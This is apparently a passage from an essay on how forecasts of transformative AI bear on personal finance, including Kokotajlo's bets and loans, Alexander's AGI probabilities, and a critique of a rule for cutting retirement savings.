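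The reader also calculated how long he could wait for his $20,000. If he was 90% sure of winning and could earn 5% a year by investing, the limit was 12 years. It fell to six because he planned to donate the money and thought donations would also become 5% less effective each year. He expected share prices to grow faster than 5% a year, which shortened the limit further. He agreed that Kokotajlo would be better off with a loan.

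Kokotajlo had already acted on his forecast in a modest way. His family hadn't paid off its student loans, and he had financed his car for as long as possible instead of paying cash. He had also made bets totaling about $1,000, due in 2027 and 2030, which he called irrational except as proof that he was serious. These choices are some evidence of what he believes, but keeping a low-interest student loan also makes financial sense for many people who have no opinion about AI.

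Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. He gives only a 25% chance that companies then take less than three years to hand over half of knowledge work to it. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen, so that AI does half of that work by the end of 2030, is about 6%. His forecast therefore doesn't commit him to betting at three to one that employment in knowledge work will collapse by the end of 2027, although one of his readers argued that it does.

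How much to save for retirement also depends on what money will be worth after transformative AI arrives. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes estimating the probability that it will not have arrived by the time you retire, and saving that percentage of what you would normally save. Under this rule, someone who accepts Ord's forecast and plans to retire in 2038 would save half as much as normal.

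The rule probably cuts savings too far. If AI doesn't arrive, you need a whole pension, and the first few thousand dollars of retirement income are worth more to you than the last few. Suppose a person divides her money between now and retirement, and each doubling of her spending benefits her equally in either period. Normally she would save half her money. If there is a 50% chance that she will have no use for the savings, she should save a third, which is two-thirds of the normal amount, while the rule would have her save only half of the normal amount. The rule also assumes that savings will be worthless after AI arrives, although someone who owns shares in AI companies might become rich.

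Commenters on Kokotajlo's list brought up the RAND researchers who reportedly stopped saving for retirement around 1950 because they expected a nuclear war. One commenter thought this was less foolish than it sounds, because the researchers had valuable skills and could start saving again once a decade or two had passed without a war. That works for a 30-year-old who can earn a good salary later. But a 60-year-old who stops saving because of a 20% annual arrival rate has about a one in three chance of reaching 65 without transformative AI and with five years of savings missing.
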